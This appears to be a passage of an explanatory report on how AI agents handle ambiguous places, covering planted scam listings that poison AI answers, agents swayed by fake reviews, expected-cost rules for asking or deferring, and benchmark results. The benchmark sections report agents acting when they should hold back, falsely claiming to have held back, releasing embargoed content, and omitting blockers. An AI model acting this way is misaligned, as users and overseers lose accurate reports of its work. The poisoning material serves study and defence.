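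In December 2025 the security company Aurascape explained how scam phone numbers get into AI answers. Scammers had placed the numbers in pages on hacked government and university websites, in YouTube descriptions and in Yelp reviews. They often wrote them as a question followed by its answer, a format that AI systems can easily quote. When asked for the official reservations number of the airline Emirates, one assistant gave a scam call centre's number. Some correct answers also drew on pages that contained scam numbers.

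Aurascape sells protection against this kind of problem, and its examples don't show how often it happens. Gizmodo ran its own quick test and got no false numbers, and the assistant Perplexity recommended using the contact details on Emirates' website.

The scams have continued. *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (Globes, September 2026) reported that researchers had detected campaigns against 374 brands, mostly airlines, travel platforms and banks. AI systems kept picking up the false phone numbers from copies in web archives after the original posts had gone. Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were outside its programme for reporting security flaws, and OpenAI closed their report because it couldn't reproduce the findings. A month later, *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reported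 that travellers were losing thousands of dollars to fake call centres.

Real map listings can carry false phone numbers too. *Looking For A Business On Google Maps?* (Williams, 2026) describes a marketing specialist's claim that scammers had added AI-generated photos with false numbers to genuine businesses' listings, and a similar complaint from May 2026 on a Google help forum. This evidence is thin, but an agent that reads photos as well as text could pick up such a number.

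Lesser-known names seem to be more vulnerable. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky shopping sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, and smaller brands were the most likely to lose out to these sites. Only 9% of the answers that showed a risky site included a warning about it. These cases concern phone numbers and websites, so they are only indirect evidence about planted locations.

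### Do agents choose the planted place?

No published experiment seems to have tested which place an agent picks when a map shows a planted one next to the real one. *ATAG* (2025), a method for analysing threats to AI agents, includes a scenario in which planted web content leads a trip planner to send a traveller to a dangerous location. The scenario shows how the attack could work but doesn't measure how often it would succeed.

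The closest test uses hotels and flights. In *Is Your LLM-Based Multi-Agent a Reliable Real-World Planner?*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had AI travel planners rank four real hotels and four invented ones, listed in random order, for a traveller. Random ranking would put a real hotel first half the time. Five of the eight models did so less often, including GPT-4o at 22%. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 78% of the time.

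In a second test, the planner had already chosen a real hotel, and fake reviewers then criticised it and praised an invented one. With one fake reviewer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept the real hotel in 99.7% of cases and GPT-4o in 82.5%. With four fake reviewers repeating one another's complaints, the rates fell to 38.7% and 1.0%.

The invented hotels offered luxury services at implausibly low prices to attract planners that were choosing what would suit a traveller best. An agent with an address has to find one particular place, so a planted landmark, such as a fig tree, needs only the right name to mislead it. The landmark wouldn't have to look too good to be true, so the main warning sign would be missing. The models tested are also old by now.

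Newer experiments suggest that the weakness persists. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) put fabricated documents among ten search results. Models accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time when one of the ten was fabricated, and at least 98.0% when five or more were. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), agents ranked options after reading about a concept the researchers had invented. When asked directly whether the concept was real, most models called it fake in 62 to 95% of trials, but it still influenced their rankings. An agent may therefore act on a false entry that it could recognise, because its task doesn't prompt it to check.

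*The Synthetic Web* (2026) builds a small artificial internet and changes only the top search result to see whether an agent looks for corroboration. A similar test for places could use an artificial town with one false entry added to its map. The map would also have to omit some places that exist in the town, or an agent could score well by refusing every instruction it couldn't confirm.

### Defences and their costs

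**Independent sources.** A second source helps only if the same person couldn't have planted both. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) found that false accident reports on the navigation app Waze also appeared on Google Maps, without verification, because the two shared data. An agent comparing the apps would have seen them agree. Planted web pages can also look independent of each other. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tests agents with false results made to look like pages from an institution, a news site and a forum, all supporting the same claim. For the parcel, an older neighbour is better corroboration than a second website, but finding a neighbour takes time, and many informal places have no second source online.

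**Age and history.** Half of the fake listings that Huang and colleagues studied lasted no more than 8.6 days before Google suspended them. An agent that ignored entries less than a month old would have avoided at least that half, but it would also miss a new shop, or a home that a community project mapped last week. Checking an entry's age also doesn't help when a scammer alters an old one. In the US, 10% of the fake listings had switched to an unrelated type of business, mostly locksmiths, after Google checked them. An agent would do better to check when the detail it needs, such as the pin or the phone number, last changed.

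**Signs of real use.** *Detecting Fake Points of Interest from Location Data* (2021) proposes using location data to find fake places automatically, since checking by hand is slow. Checks that rely on people's movements probably work best at busy places. A farmhouse with two visitors a week produces little more location data than a place that doesn't exist. The same shortage of records limits learning from use.

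**Confirmation by the recipient.** The uncle knows where he lives, so the agent can rely on his answer however many planted pages contradict it. The agent has to reach him through a number the customer already had, because the number on a planted listing leads to the person who planted it, who will confirm the false address. Asking the recipient adds delay, and sometimes he doesn't answer.

**Stricter checks before payment or disclosure.** Looking up the café does no harm, but paying someone, handing over the parcel or revealing the uncle's phone number could. An agent can therefore search freely and require stronger evidence only before those steps. This delays some ordinary orders, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

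Yao and colleagues added a GPT-4o agent to check each piece of information and label it as reliable or not. This helped several of the weaker models a great deal, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet often did worse with it, probably because GPT-4o was itself easy to fool.

### Real places that look fake

All of these defences except the uncle's confirmation work better for places that already have good records. The simplest rule, to trust only well-documented places, would stop most planted entries but also exclude many real homes. Requiring a full address from all three map services would reject 54% of the points from Padilla's successful deliveries in Bayamón. Even accepting an address from any one service would reject at least 10%.

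Even a warning sign that is much more common among fakes can mostly flag genuine places. The share of flagged entries that are really fake is

a × f ÷ (a × f + (1 − a) × g)

where a is the share of all entries that are fake, f is the share of fake entries that show the sign, and g is the share of genuine entries that show it. Huang and colleagues found that 67% of fake US listings had changed ZIP code after verification, compared with 9% of active ones. That looks like a strong signal, but only about 0.4% of all listings were fake on an average day, so roughly 3% of the listings it flagged would be fake and the other 97% genuine. For locksmiths, where 42.7% of listings were fake, the same sign would be right about 86% of the time. An agent should therefore be much more suspicious in trades and places with a history of fraud than elsewhere.

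Asking a model whether a place is real has a similar problem. The models in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* may have recognised that the concept was invented partly because they had never come across it. Most models have never come across the uncle's fig tree either, so they might call it fake too.

Map companies face the same conflict. Huang and colleagues say that verification by postcard works mostly in countries with formal addresses, and that places without them, such as Dubai, may need human reviewers who know the language and culture. Reviewers cost more than postcards, so companies have a financial reason to leave such places off the map.

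The agent would do better to treat "no record" and "probably fake" as different results. A new locksmith listing with a recently moved pin deserves suspicion. If a customer describes an unmapped house where their uncle lives, the agent only needs someone to confirm where it is. If residents then add the corner to the map under the name they use, the next person to search for the old fig tree will find a genuine entry alongside any false one.

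## Choosing between a guess, a question and a human

The parcel agent has used other addresses that mention the fig tree to find the corner where the tree stood, and it has dropped the café. Street photographs show a house with a black gate about 150 metres east of that corner, and there is another black gate a little closer to the corner. The agent gives the farther house a probability of 0.7 and the closer one 0.2. It keeps the remaining 0.1 for "none of these", since the uncle may have repainted his gate or the agent may have the wrong corner.

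The agent can guess and book the van to the more likely house, ask the customer or her uncle a clarifying question, or defer the decision to a human, such as a dispatcher who knows the town. The best choice depends on how likely each option is to lead to a mistake and how serious the mistake would be.

### The sums for the parcel

Each option has a cost of its own and leaves some chance of error. Its expected cost, meaning the average over many similar cases, is

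expected cost = cost of taking the option + chance that it still ends in error × L

where L is the cost of the error. The agent should take the option with the lowest total. All the costs have to be in the same unit, which could be roughly a dollar here.

Suppose guessing costs nothing extra, since the agent has to book a van anyway. Asking the customer a question costs 2, for their time and the delay, and leaves a 5% chance of error because people misread questions and misremember streets. Handing the case to a human costs 6 and leaves a 1% chance of error. The guess is wrong if the uncle doesn't live in the likelier house, and the probability of that is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

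| Cost of an error (L) | Guess: 0.3 × L | Ask: 2 + 0.05 × L | Defer: 6 + 0.01 × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **1.50** | 2.25 | 6.05 |
| 20 | 6.00 | **3.00** | 6.20 |
| 500 | 150.00 | 27.00 | **11.00** |

L might be 5 for a bundle of leaflets and 20 for an ordinary parcel that the courier would have to fetch back and deliver again. It could easily reach 500 for medicine that the uncle needs the same day.

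Guessing and asking have the same expected loss when 0.3L = 2 + 0.05L, which gives L = 8. Asking and deferring have the same expected loss when 2 + 0.05L = 6 + 0.01L, which gives L = 100. So guessing is best when L is below 8, asking when L is between 8 and 100, and deferring when L is above 100. The agent is equally sure of the house in all three rows of the table, but the best choice differs in each. A rule such as "act if you are at least 70% sure" would therefore suit the leaflets but be too risky for the medicine.

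The formula treats every mistake as equally bad, but confusing two houses on the same street is a much smaller problem than confusing two on opposite sides of town. If the uncle lives at the closer house, whoever takes in the parcel at the other one is his neighbour and will probably carry it over. That mistake might count as only 3, while misdelivering a parcel meant for another street still counts as 20. Guessing then comes to 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.6, slightly less than the 3 for asking.

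### Where this reasoning comes from

In the 1950s the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should refuse to read one and leave it to a person. Under his reject rule, which he developed further in 1970, the machine accepts its best reading only if the probability is at least

1 − (cost of refusing ÷ cost of an error)

Chow's rule assumes that a refusal doesn't itself end in error. Questions about addresses sometimes do, so the parcel agent also has to subtract the error that remains after asking. It should guess rather than ask only if its probability for the leading house is above

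1 − 0.05 − 2 ÷ L

This threshold is 0.55 when L is 5 and 0.85 when L is 20. For the medicine, the best alternative is the human, and the same reasoning gives a threshold of 0.99 − 6 ÷ 500, or about 0.98.

The agent can also do the same sum by calculating the value of information, which is the amount by which the expected cost falls if it learns something before it chooses. Ronald Howard set out this idea for engineers in *Information Value Theory* (1966). A question about the parcel lowers the expected cost of an error from 0.3L to 0.05L, so it is worth 0.25L. That is 1.25 for the leaflets, less than the question costs, and 5 for the ordinary parcel.

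Information has value only if it could change what the agent does. Asking the customer for a postcode wastes her time if every house on the list shares it, however unsure the agent is. The same calculation also limits how much the agent should pay for information. Even perfect knowledge of where the uncle lives would save only 6 on the ordinary parcel, so a local guide who charges 10 isn't worth hiring for it.

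Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this reasoning to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which lists twelve principles for software that sometimes acts on its own. His program LookOut read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was moderate, and opened the calendar and began to fill in the appointment if it was high. The thresholds between these responses depended on the benefits and drawbacks of each.

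Horvitz also considered what the person was doing, because an interruption is more disruptive when someone is busy. The cost of 2 for a question about the parcel is an average. It might be close to zero if the customer is still typing to the agent, and far more than 2 if she is asleep and the van leaves at six. It probably also rises with the number of questions. Customers who are asked about every parcel may start to tap "yes" without reading, which would also raise the 5%.

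One of the principles is that software should do less when its guess is less certain. If LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it could still show the right part of the calendar. Similarly, the parcel agent could have the courier hold the parcel at a shop near the corner, which works for either house.

### Options that the table leaves out

**Looking for more evidence.** Suppose the customer has let the agent read her old messages to her uncle. A search costs 0.5, and there is a 40% chance that it turns up his address, which would reduce the risk of error to 2%. If it finds nothing, the agent is back where it started. For the ordinary parcel, searching first costs on average

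0.5 + 0.4 × (0.02 × 20) + 0.6 × 3 = 2.46

which is less than the 3 for asking straight away. For the medicine, the same search is very slightly wasteful. It brings the total to 0.5 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 11 = 11.1, compared with 11 for going to the dispatcher at once. These sums assume that the search brings in something new.

**Taking a reversible first step.** An ambulance dispatcher who can't tell which of two houses a caller means can send the crew towards the street and keep asking while they drive, since the drive is useful whichever house it is. For the parcel, the agent can reserve a van that it can still cancel in the morning. The OpenAI (2025) version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, calls for extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

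An action can be reversible for one person and not for another. The agent can cancel a van, but it can't take back the uncle's phone number after giving it to a stranger.

**Acting and stating the assumption.** The agent can book the van for the next day and tell the customer which house it chose, so that she needs to reply only if it is wrong. Suppose reading the message costs her 0.5, changing the booking costs 1, and she catches 80% of wrong choices in time. The agent's 30% chance of error then splits into 24% that she corrects and 6% that she misses. For the ordinary parcel the total is

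0.5 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.06 × 20 = 1.94

Stating the assumption has a lower loss than guessing, asking or deferring, but this depends heavily on her catching 80% of the wrong choices. If she catches fewer than about 61%, an ordinary question is better, because the van can't leave until she answers it. For the medicine, stating the assumption gives a loss of about 31 even if she catches 80%, which is worse than asking. It also works only if she can tell from the message that the house is wrong, and someone who hasn't visited for years may not be able to tell from a bare pin on a map.

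### Keeping every plausible option

The calculations above need a probability for each house. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can use rough scores instead, as long as there is a set of past cases with known answers. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind published KnowNo, a robotics system that uses conformal prediction to decide whether to act or ask. In *AmbiK*, a paper presenting a dataset of ambiguous kitchen instructions, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) describe KnowNo as the first popular method to combine conformal prediction with a language model in a robot.

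A typical problem for KnowNo is an instruction to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. Applied to addresses, its method would work like this:

1. For each of N past instructions whose right answer is known, a language model lists the possible places and gives each a probability.
2. The software records a score for each instruction, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right place. A high score means that the model did badly.
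3. The developer chooses a tolerable error rate ε, such as 10%.
4. The software sorts the scores from low to high and picks the one in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
5. For a new instruction, the agent keeps every place with a probability of at least 1 − q.
6. If one place is left, the agent acts on it. If several are left, it asks.

With 99 past deliveries and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the agent keeps places with a probability of at least 0.15. Both black gates stay on the list, so the agent asks. If the model did better on the past deliveries and the 90th score is 0.75, the cutoff rises to 0.25. Only the more likely house is left, so the agent books the van.

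If the new instruction comes from the same mix as the past ones, the list will contain the right place at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but the lists will then be longer, so the customer will have to answer more questions.

The 90% applies to all instructions together, including those where the agent asks. Suppose the agent handles 100 instructions, acts alone on 60 and asks about 40. The guarantee allows ten failures, and all ten could be among the 60, which would make one in six of the bookings it made alone wrong. The error rate also doesn't account for L, so an agent that used one setting for everything would send medicine as readily as leaflets.

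### Unfamiliar towns and missing places

The guarantee no longer holds if the agent moves to a town where people give addresses differently. Past deliveries in a district with numbered streets provide very little evidence of how well a model handles an address that refers to a tree that is no longer there.

Even within one town, an average can hide a large difference between areas. If nine in ten past deliveries went to urban addresses, the method could miss 5% of the urban places and 55% of the rural ones and still reach 90% overall. A courier company could calibrate the two areas separately, but it has fewer records for the rural area.

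The guarantee also holds only if the right place is among the options, since a cutoff can only remove places. Suppose the agent takes its options from a map that lacks 15 of the 99 houses. Those 15 instructions get the worst possible score, 1, so the 90th score is also 1 and the cutoff falls to zero. The agent then keeps every option and asks about nearly every parcel, but never offers the missing house. This could well happen in rural Bayamón, where the map services had even larger gaps.

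If only 5% of the houses are missing, the problem is harder to notice because the method still appears to work. But the missing houses use up half of the permitted errors.

KnowNo reduces this problem by adding a "not listed here" option. In the past deliveries, that option counts as the right answer whenever the house was missing from the list, so the software can measure how much probability the model gives it in such cases. If "not listed here" is the only option left, the agent shouldn't treat having a single option as permission to book, because it still needs another source.

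### Later versions

Two later methods that Ivanova and colleagues tested change how the options get their scores. LAP (2024) multiplies each probability by a measure of whether the action is possible. One version checks whether every object an option mentions is in the room, and another uses the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether the action is possible and safe. The object check makes sense in a kitchen, where the robot has a full list of what is there. If a map replaced that list, the check would reject the correct reading of the parcel instruction, because the fig tree isn't on the map.

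LofreeCP (2024) works with models whose internal probabilities are hidden, including many commercial ones. Ivanova and colleagues also cite a method by Lidard and colleagues (2024) that accounts for the risk of choosing a wrong action. This change matters most for addresses because it brings something like L back into the decision.

Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo, LAP and LofreeCP on 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions and 1,000 clear ones. All three had difficulty, and the results suggested that a model's internal probabilities are a poor measure of how unsure it should be. The four language models in the test date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

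### Rules written in advance

A developer can also settle the choice in advance with a written rule. Padilla uses a table that links an address's round-trip offset to what a system may do with the address.

| Round-trip offset | Permitted action |
|---|---|
| Under 50 m | Act without a human |
| 50 to 200 m | Verify before acting |
| 200 to 500 m | Get a human to confirm |
| 500 m to 2 km | Do not act without a human |
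| Over 2 km | Raise an alert and have a human review it |
| No result | Cannot start |

The table is easy to follow and audit. Two programmers who apply it to the same address will get the same result, and a court or a customer could check afterwards whether the system followed it. But its limits are the same for every job, so an offset of 60 metres would delay a leaflet delivery, while one of 40 metres would let a drone lower medicine into somebody else's yard. An offset also isn't a probability, so the developer still has to measure how often the addresses in each row are right.

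Padilla intends the table mainly for the automatic tests that programmers run whenever they change their software. The suggested test fails if the median offset is above 50 metres or any single result is off by more than 2 kilometres. All three services would have failed it in Bayamón, because even Nominatim had a few results that far off. Limiting the share of results with such large offsets would be more useful than allowing none, because it would distinguish Nominatim from Google, which had far more of them.

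The parcel agent can't apply the table to the customer's phrase because the phrase has no known starting point. AI companies' more general rules about unclear instructions do cover this case.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to what people intend. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). For the parcel, an order the customer sent to her uncle last year would be this kind of context.

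*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the new Model Spec's guidance on ambiguity. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the meanings where it can. It should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and it should check with the user if it expects that they might not endorse the request on reflection. It also shouldn't let context override the details of a request, so it should give little weight to last year's address if the customer now mentions a different gate.

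A chatbot can easily cover every meaning of a question by answering each one in the same reply. An agent with a single parcel can't send it to both houses, but it could send one of the leaflets to each. The extra copy would cut the chance of missing the uncle from 30% to 10%.

According to Mowshowitz, the new version also lets users explicitly override one of the safeguards, the principle of controlling and communicating side effects. It is now a default, but it used to be at the highest level, which nobody outside OpenAI could override. A customer could presumably tell the agent to book the van and stop bothering her with details. That is reasonable if she is the one who would suffer from a mistake, but less reasonable if her uncle would.

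An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec put the instruction to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions at an even weaker level, called "guideline" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). A model could set guidelines aside because of hints in the context, without anyone telling it to. For example, an agent might have stopped asking questions because the customer had ignored its last three.

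Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, gives similar advice. Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and shouldn't assume too much about what the person "really" wants. Because waiting for a human can take a lot of time on a long task, the constitution suggests that Claude find a way to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and reversible. Claude should be especially careful just before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. This reasoning is close to the expected-cost rule, put in ordinary language.

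The Model Spec and the constitution differ less on unclear instructions than one would expect from Mowshowitz's description of the first as rules of action and the second as an attempt to shape character. Both leave the model to judge when a question is worthwhile, and neither gives it figures to judge by. An agent following either one could reasonably book the van or ask about the ordinary parcel, and a customer couldn't predict which. Models also don't always follow these documents. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

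As a middle way, Ivanova and colleagues suggest sorting instructions by type and deciding in advance how readily the robot should ask about each. The robot should always ask when the answer depends on someone's taste, such as which mug they want, and seldom ask when common sense settles it. It can ask more freely when safety is involved, because people then mind obvious questions less. A courier company could do the same by giving leaflets, ordinary goods and medicine different values of L and using the formula within each group.

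### When the numbers are guesses

The main objection to the expected-cost rule is that its inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured the 0.7 for the likelier house, the 5% or the L of 20. On this view, the formula only makes a hunch look like a calculation, and it would be more honest to use a plain rule such as "always ask".

There is good evidence that the probabilities can be badly wrong. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents state their confidence at each step of tasks such as online shopping and household chores. GPT-5.1's stated confidence was higher than its success rate on all five sets of tasks, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the tasks and the prompt.

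Asking an agent for more estimates may also distract it a little. Agents completed 28.6% of their tasks on average when the prompt required only a confidence figure, and 27.0% when they also had to keep a record of their doubts and judge whether the request was complete. The difference is small and could be partly chance, but Matsnev found that some agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on the task.

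The same study shows why a fixed threshold isn't a safe alternative. The agents rated how incomplete each request was from 0 to 1, and asked a question when the rating reached a threshold. On household tasks, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 asked about from 48% to 4%. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp still asked about nearly all the incomplete requests, and asked far fewer unnecessary questions about complete ones. So a threshold that improves one model can make another ask almost no questions, and a developer who changes models has to set it again.

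Changing one number at a time tests how much the errors matter for the parcel. The second row of the table lowers the agent's 0.7 by 24 points, the smallest gap for GPT-5.1.

| What changes | Guessing is cheapest below | Deferral is cheapest above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | L = 8 | L = 100 |
| The likelier house has a probability of 0.46 | 4.1 | 100 |
| The likelier house has a probability of 0.9 | 40 | 100 |
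| A question costs 4 | 16 | 50 |
| A question leaves a 20% chance of error | 20 | 21 |
| A human costs 12 | 8 | 250 |
| A human leaves a 3% chance of error | 8 | 200 |

The boundaries move a long way, but the decisions change less. Deferring to a human remains the best option for the medicine in every row. The decision for the leaflets changes from a guess to a question only if the probability of the likelier house drops to 0.46. The decision for the ordinary parcel is the most sensitive. It changes to a guess if the likelier house has a probability of 0.9, and if a question leaves a 20% chance of error, all three options have an expected loss of about 6.

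Choosing the wrong option near a boundary also does little harm. If L is 10, the expected loss is 3 for guessing and 2.5 for asking, so an agent that guesses when it should ask loses an extra half unit on average. If L is 500, the expected loss from guessing is 139 higher than from deferring. Rough numbers are therefore good enough to keep an agent away from the worst choices, even though they can't settle the close ones. They also show that the chance of error after a question matters a great deal and is worth measuring, which a courier company can do by comparing customers' answers with where the parcels ended up.

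Deferring to a human is never worthwhile if the human is no more accurate than the customer's answer, because it costs more than asking the customer and gains nothing. A dispatcher in another city looking at the same map could easily be no more accurate than the customer.

The worst case is an overconfident agent making a decision where a mistake would be serious. If it gives a house a probability of 0.99 and L is 500, guessing appears to have an expected loss of 5, compared with 11 for deferral, so it sends the medicine. If such guesses are right only 80% of the time, the true expected loss is 100. The formula can't correct this because the error is in the probability the agent put into it.

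Records of past deliveries can help, but only if they are extensive. To justify guessing where to deliver the medicine, the agent needs to be right about 98% of the time. If 98 of its last 100 guesses in the town were right, its true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 93% to nearly 100%. At 93%, the average loss from guessing would be 35, more than three times the loss from deferring. Few villages have even 100 such records. When an error would do this much harm and there are few records, the agent should defer however confident it is.

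The cost of an error, L, also depends on whose losses are counted. A courier company that pays at most 20 in compensation for a lost parcel would set L at 20 and ask a question. If the parcel is worth 500 to the customer, she would want a dispatcher to check the address. The company pays the dispatcher, while most of the loss falls on the customer and her uncle, so a company that counts only its own costs will defer to a dispatcher too rarely. The booking form could at least ask the customer what a wrong delivery would cost her and use that figure for L.

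## What AI agents do with ambiguous instructions

The expected-cost rule helps only if the agent knows it has a choice to make. If it searches for the old fig tree, finds the café and books the van, it never compares a guess with a question. It can go wrong here in three ways:

1. It doesn't notice that the instruction could mean more than one place.
2. It notices, but acts without asking.
3. It asks when nothing was unclear, or when it could have found the answer itself.

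An agent may act on an ambiguous address or place name because it doesn't notice the ambiguity, in which case it needs better information about places. It may also notice the ambiguity and act anyway, without using the information it already has. Most tests record only what the agent did, so their results don't show which failure occurred.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured separately whether models notice ambiguity and whether they ask about it. They used 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, 575 of which have more than one reasonable reading. A typical ambiguous question is "Who played Annie?", because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one test, ten models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each question was ambiguous. The newest model was GPT-4.1, and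 none used tools.

The table shows six of the models and the average for all ten. The last column gives the results when the models also received Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous (%) | Called clear questions ambiguous (%) | Asked about ambiguous questions (%) | Asked, with passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
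| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Average of ten | 61.9 | 49.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

GPT-4.1 called three-quarters of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked about almost none of them. However, it also called half of the clear questions ambiguous, so some of its correct judgments were probably luck. A rough correction is

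share recognised = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

where a is the share of ambiguous questions that the model called ambiguous, and c is the share of clear ones. This gives 49% for GPT-4.1, 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5% for Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet therefore recognised far more ambiguity than they asked about, while Qwen could hardly tell the two kinds of question apart.

The models that asked for clarification most often were not good at recognizing when they needed it. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones.

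The test may understate how openly the models handled ambiguity. The prompt asked them for an answer, and a reply that covered several readings counted as an answer. The models rarely asked for clarification, but when they didn't ask, they may sometimes have covered several readings rather than silently picking one.

The retrieved passages made answers more accurate, but they can't show which version of Annie the user had in mind. They also made most models more likely to judge a clear question clear, but didn't consistently help them spot ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question has an answer. A map result could have the same effect. An agent that has read the café's address and opening hours may be less likely to ask about the tree than one whose search found nothing.

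Compared with people, the models also more often attributed a question's ambiguity to two things sharing a name, and less often to unclear scope, such as whether the question was about a whole war or a single battle. An agent with the same tendency would be more likely to detect that two cafés are called The Old Fig Tree than that "downtown" has no agreed boundary.

### Agents that go ahead when they should stop

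Newer models that use tools do better, but they still act too often. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail. The agent should complete one task, but the other contains a problem that should make it refuse or ask. For example, a file's details might date a policy to 2024 while the official register lists 2025.

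Pairs distinguish good judgment from general caution. An agent that always acts passes every task in which it should act, but it fails every pair. An agent that always refuses also fails every pair, and one that chose at random would pass at most a quarter of them.

| Model | Acted when it should (%) | Held back when it should (%) | Passed both in a pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
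| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Average of 17 | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have nearly the same score for pairs, but Gemini would send more parcels to doubtful addresses, while Claude would hold back more parcels with good addresses. Some failures to act may come from tool problems rather than caution, so the table doesn't show the exact rate of needless refusals.

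Pass rates varied widely by kind of problem. On average, models passed 67% of the pairs in which the agent might lack a tool it needed, 51% with a missing detail, 39% with an ambiguous action and 28% with conflicting evidence. The last two kinds are the most similar to the problems with addresses. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model ran them once, so one model's score in one category could be off by about 17 percentage points.

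Agents were no more careful when asked to act than when asked for information. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that involved an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. An agent that considered the consequences of a mistake would hold back more often when asked to act.

In some of these failures, the agent seems to have noticed the problem but not asked about it. In tasks where the problem emerged only after the agent had started work, 74% of failures happened after a tool had returned evidence of it. The agent may not have registered that evidence in every case, but in some there is little doubt that it did. GPT-5.4, for example, repeated a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content anyway.

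Across generations, Claude models improved at holding back by 13 points and Gemini models by 22, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek series got worse at it while getting better at acting. A developer who upgrades a courier agent because the new model completes more bookings could therefore also get more wrong bookings.

AgentAbstain scores a refusal the same as a useful question. An agent that told the customer "I can't deliver this" would pass, even though asking her uncle one question might have clarified the address.

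### Problems that the agent doesn't report

Whether a mistake can still be put right depends partly on what the agent tells the customer. Liu and colleagues sorted the results for the tasks in which the agent should hold back into four groups:

| What the agent did | Share of runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9 |
| Went ahead and didn't mention a problem | 19.7 |
| Held back but didn't clearly refuse or ask | 17.8 |
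| Went ahead and then claimed to have held back | 2.6 |

An agent that stops without explaining why does no harm at first, but the customer may think the parcel is on its way. The last group is the smallest and the most misleading. GPT-5.1 behaved this way in about one in ten runs that involved an action.

The order of steps also matters. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled first and then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An agent arranging a parcel delivery would make the same mistake if it booked a van it couldn't cancel before asking the customer which house she meant.

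In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

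An omission like this would be hard to detect in a delivery. Suppose the agent can't find the fig tree, uses the café instead and reports that it has booked the van. The report is true, but it gives the customer no reason to check the address. If the agent adds that it couldn't find the tree, she will probably see the mistake at once. OpenAI's tests didn't involve places, but a missing landmark blocks a task in much the same way as a missing file.

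### Whether asking improves the result

An agent that asks for clarification still has to use the answer. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models could normally complete and put faults into the instructions. A fault could affect the goal, a premise, a parameter (a detail the agent needed) or the wording. One set of tasks involved operating systems and databases, which an agent can explore. The other used APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to outside services. Booking a courier resembles the API tasks.

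Seven models first worked without being allowed to ask questions, then tried again with a simulated user who knew the original goal. The falls in the table are relative, so a 50% fall means the success rate halved. The last column is the average of the individual models' results.

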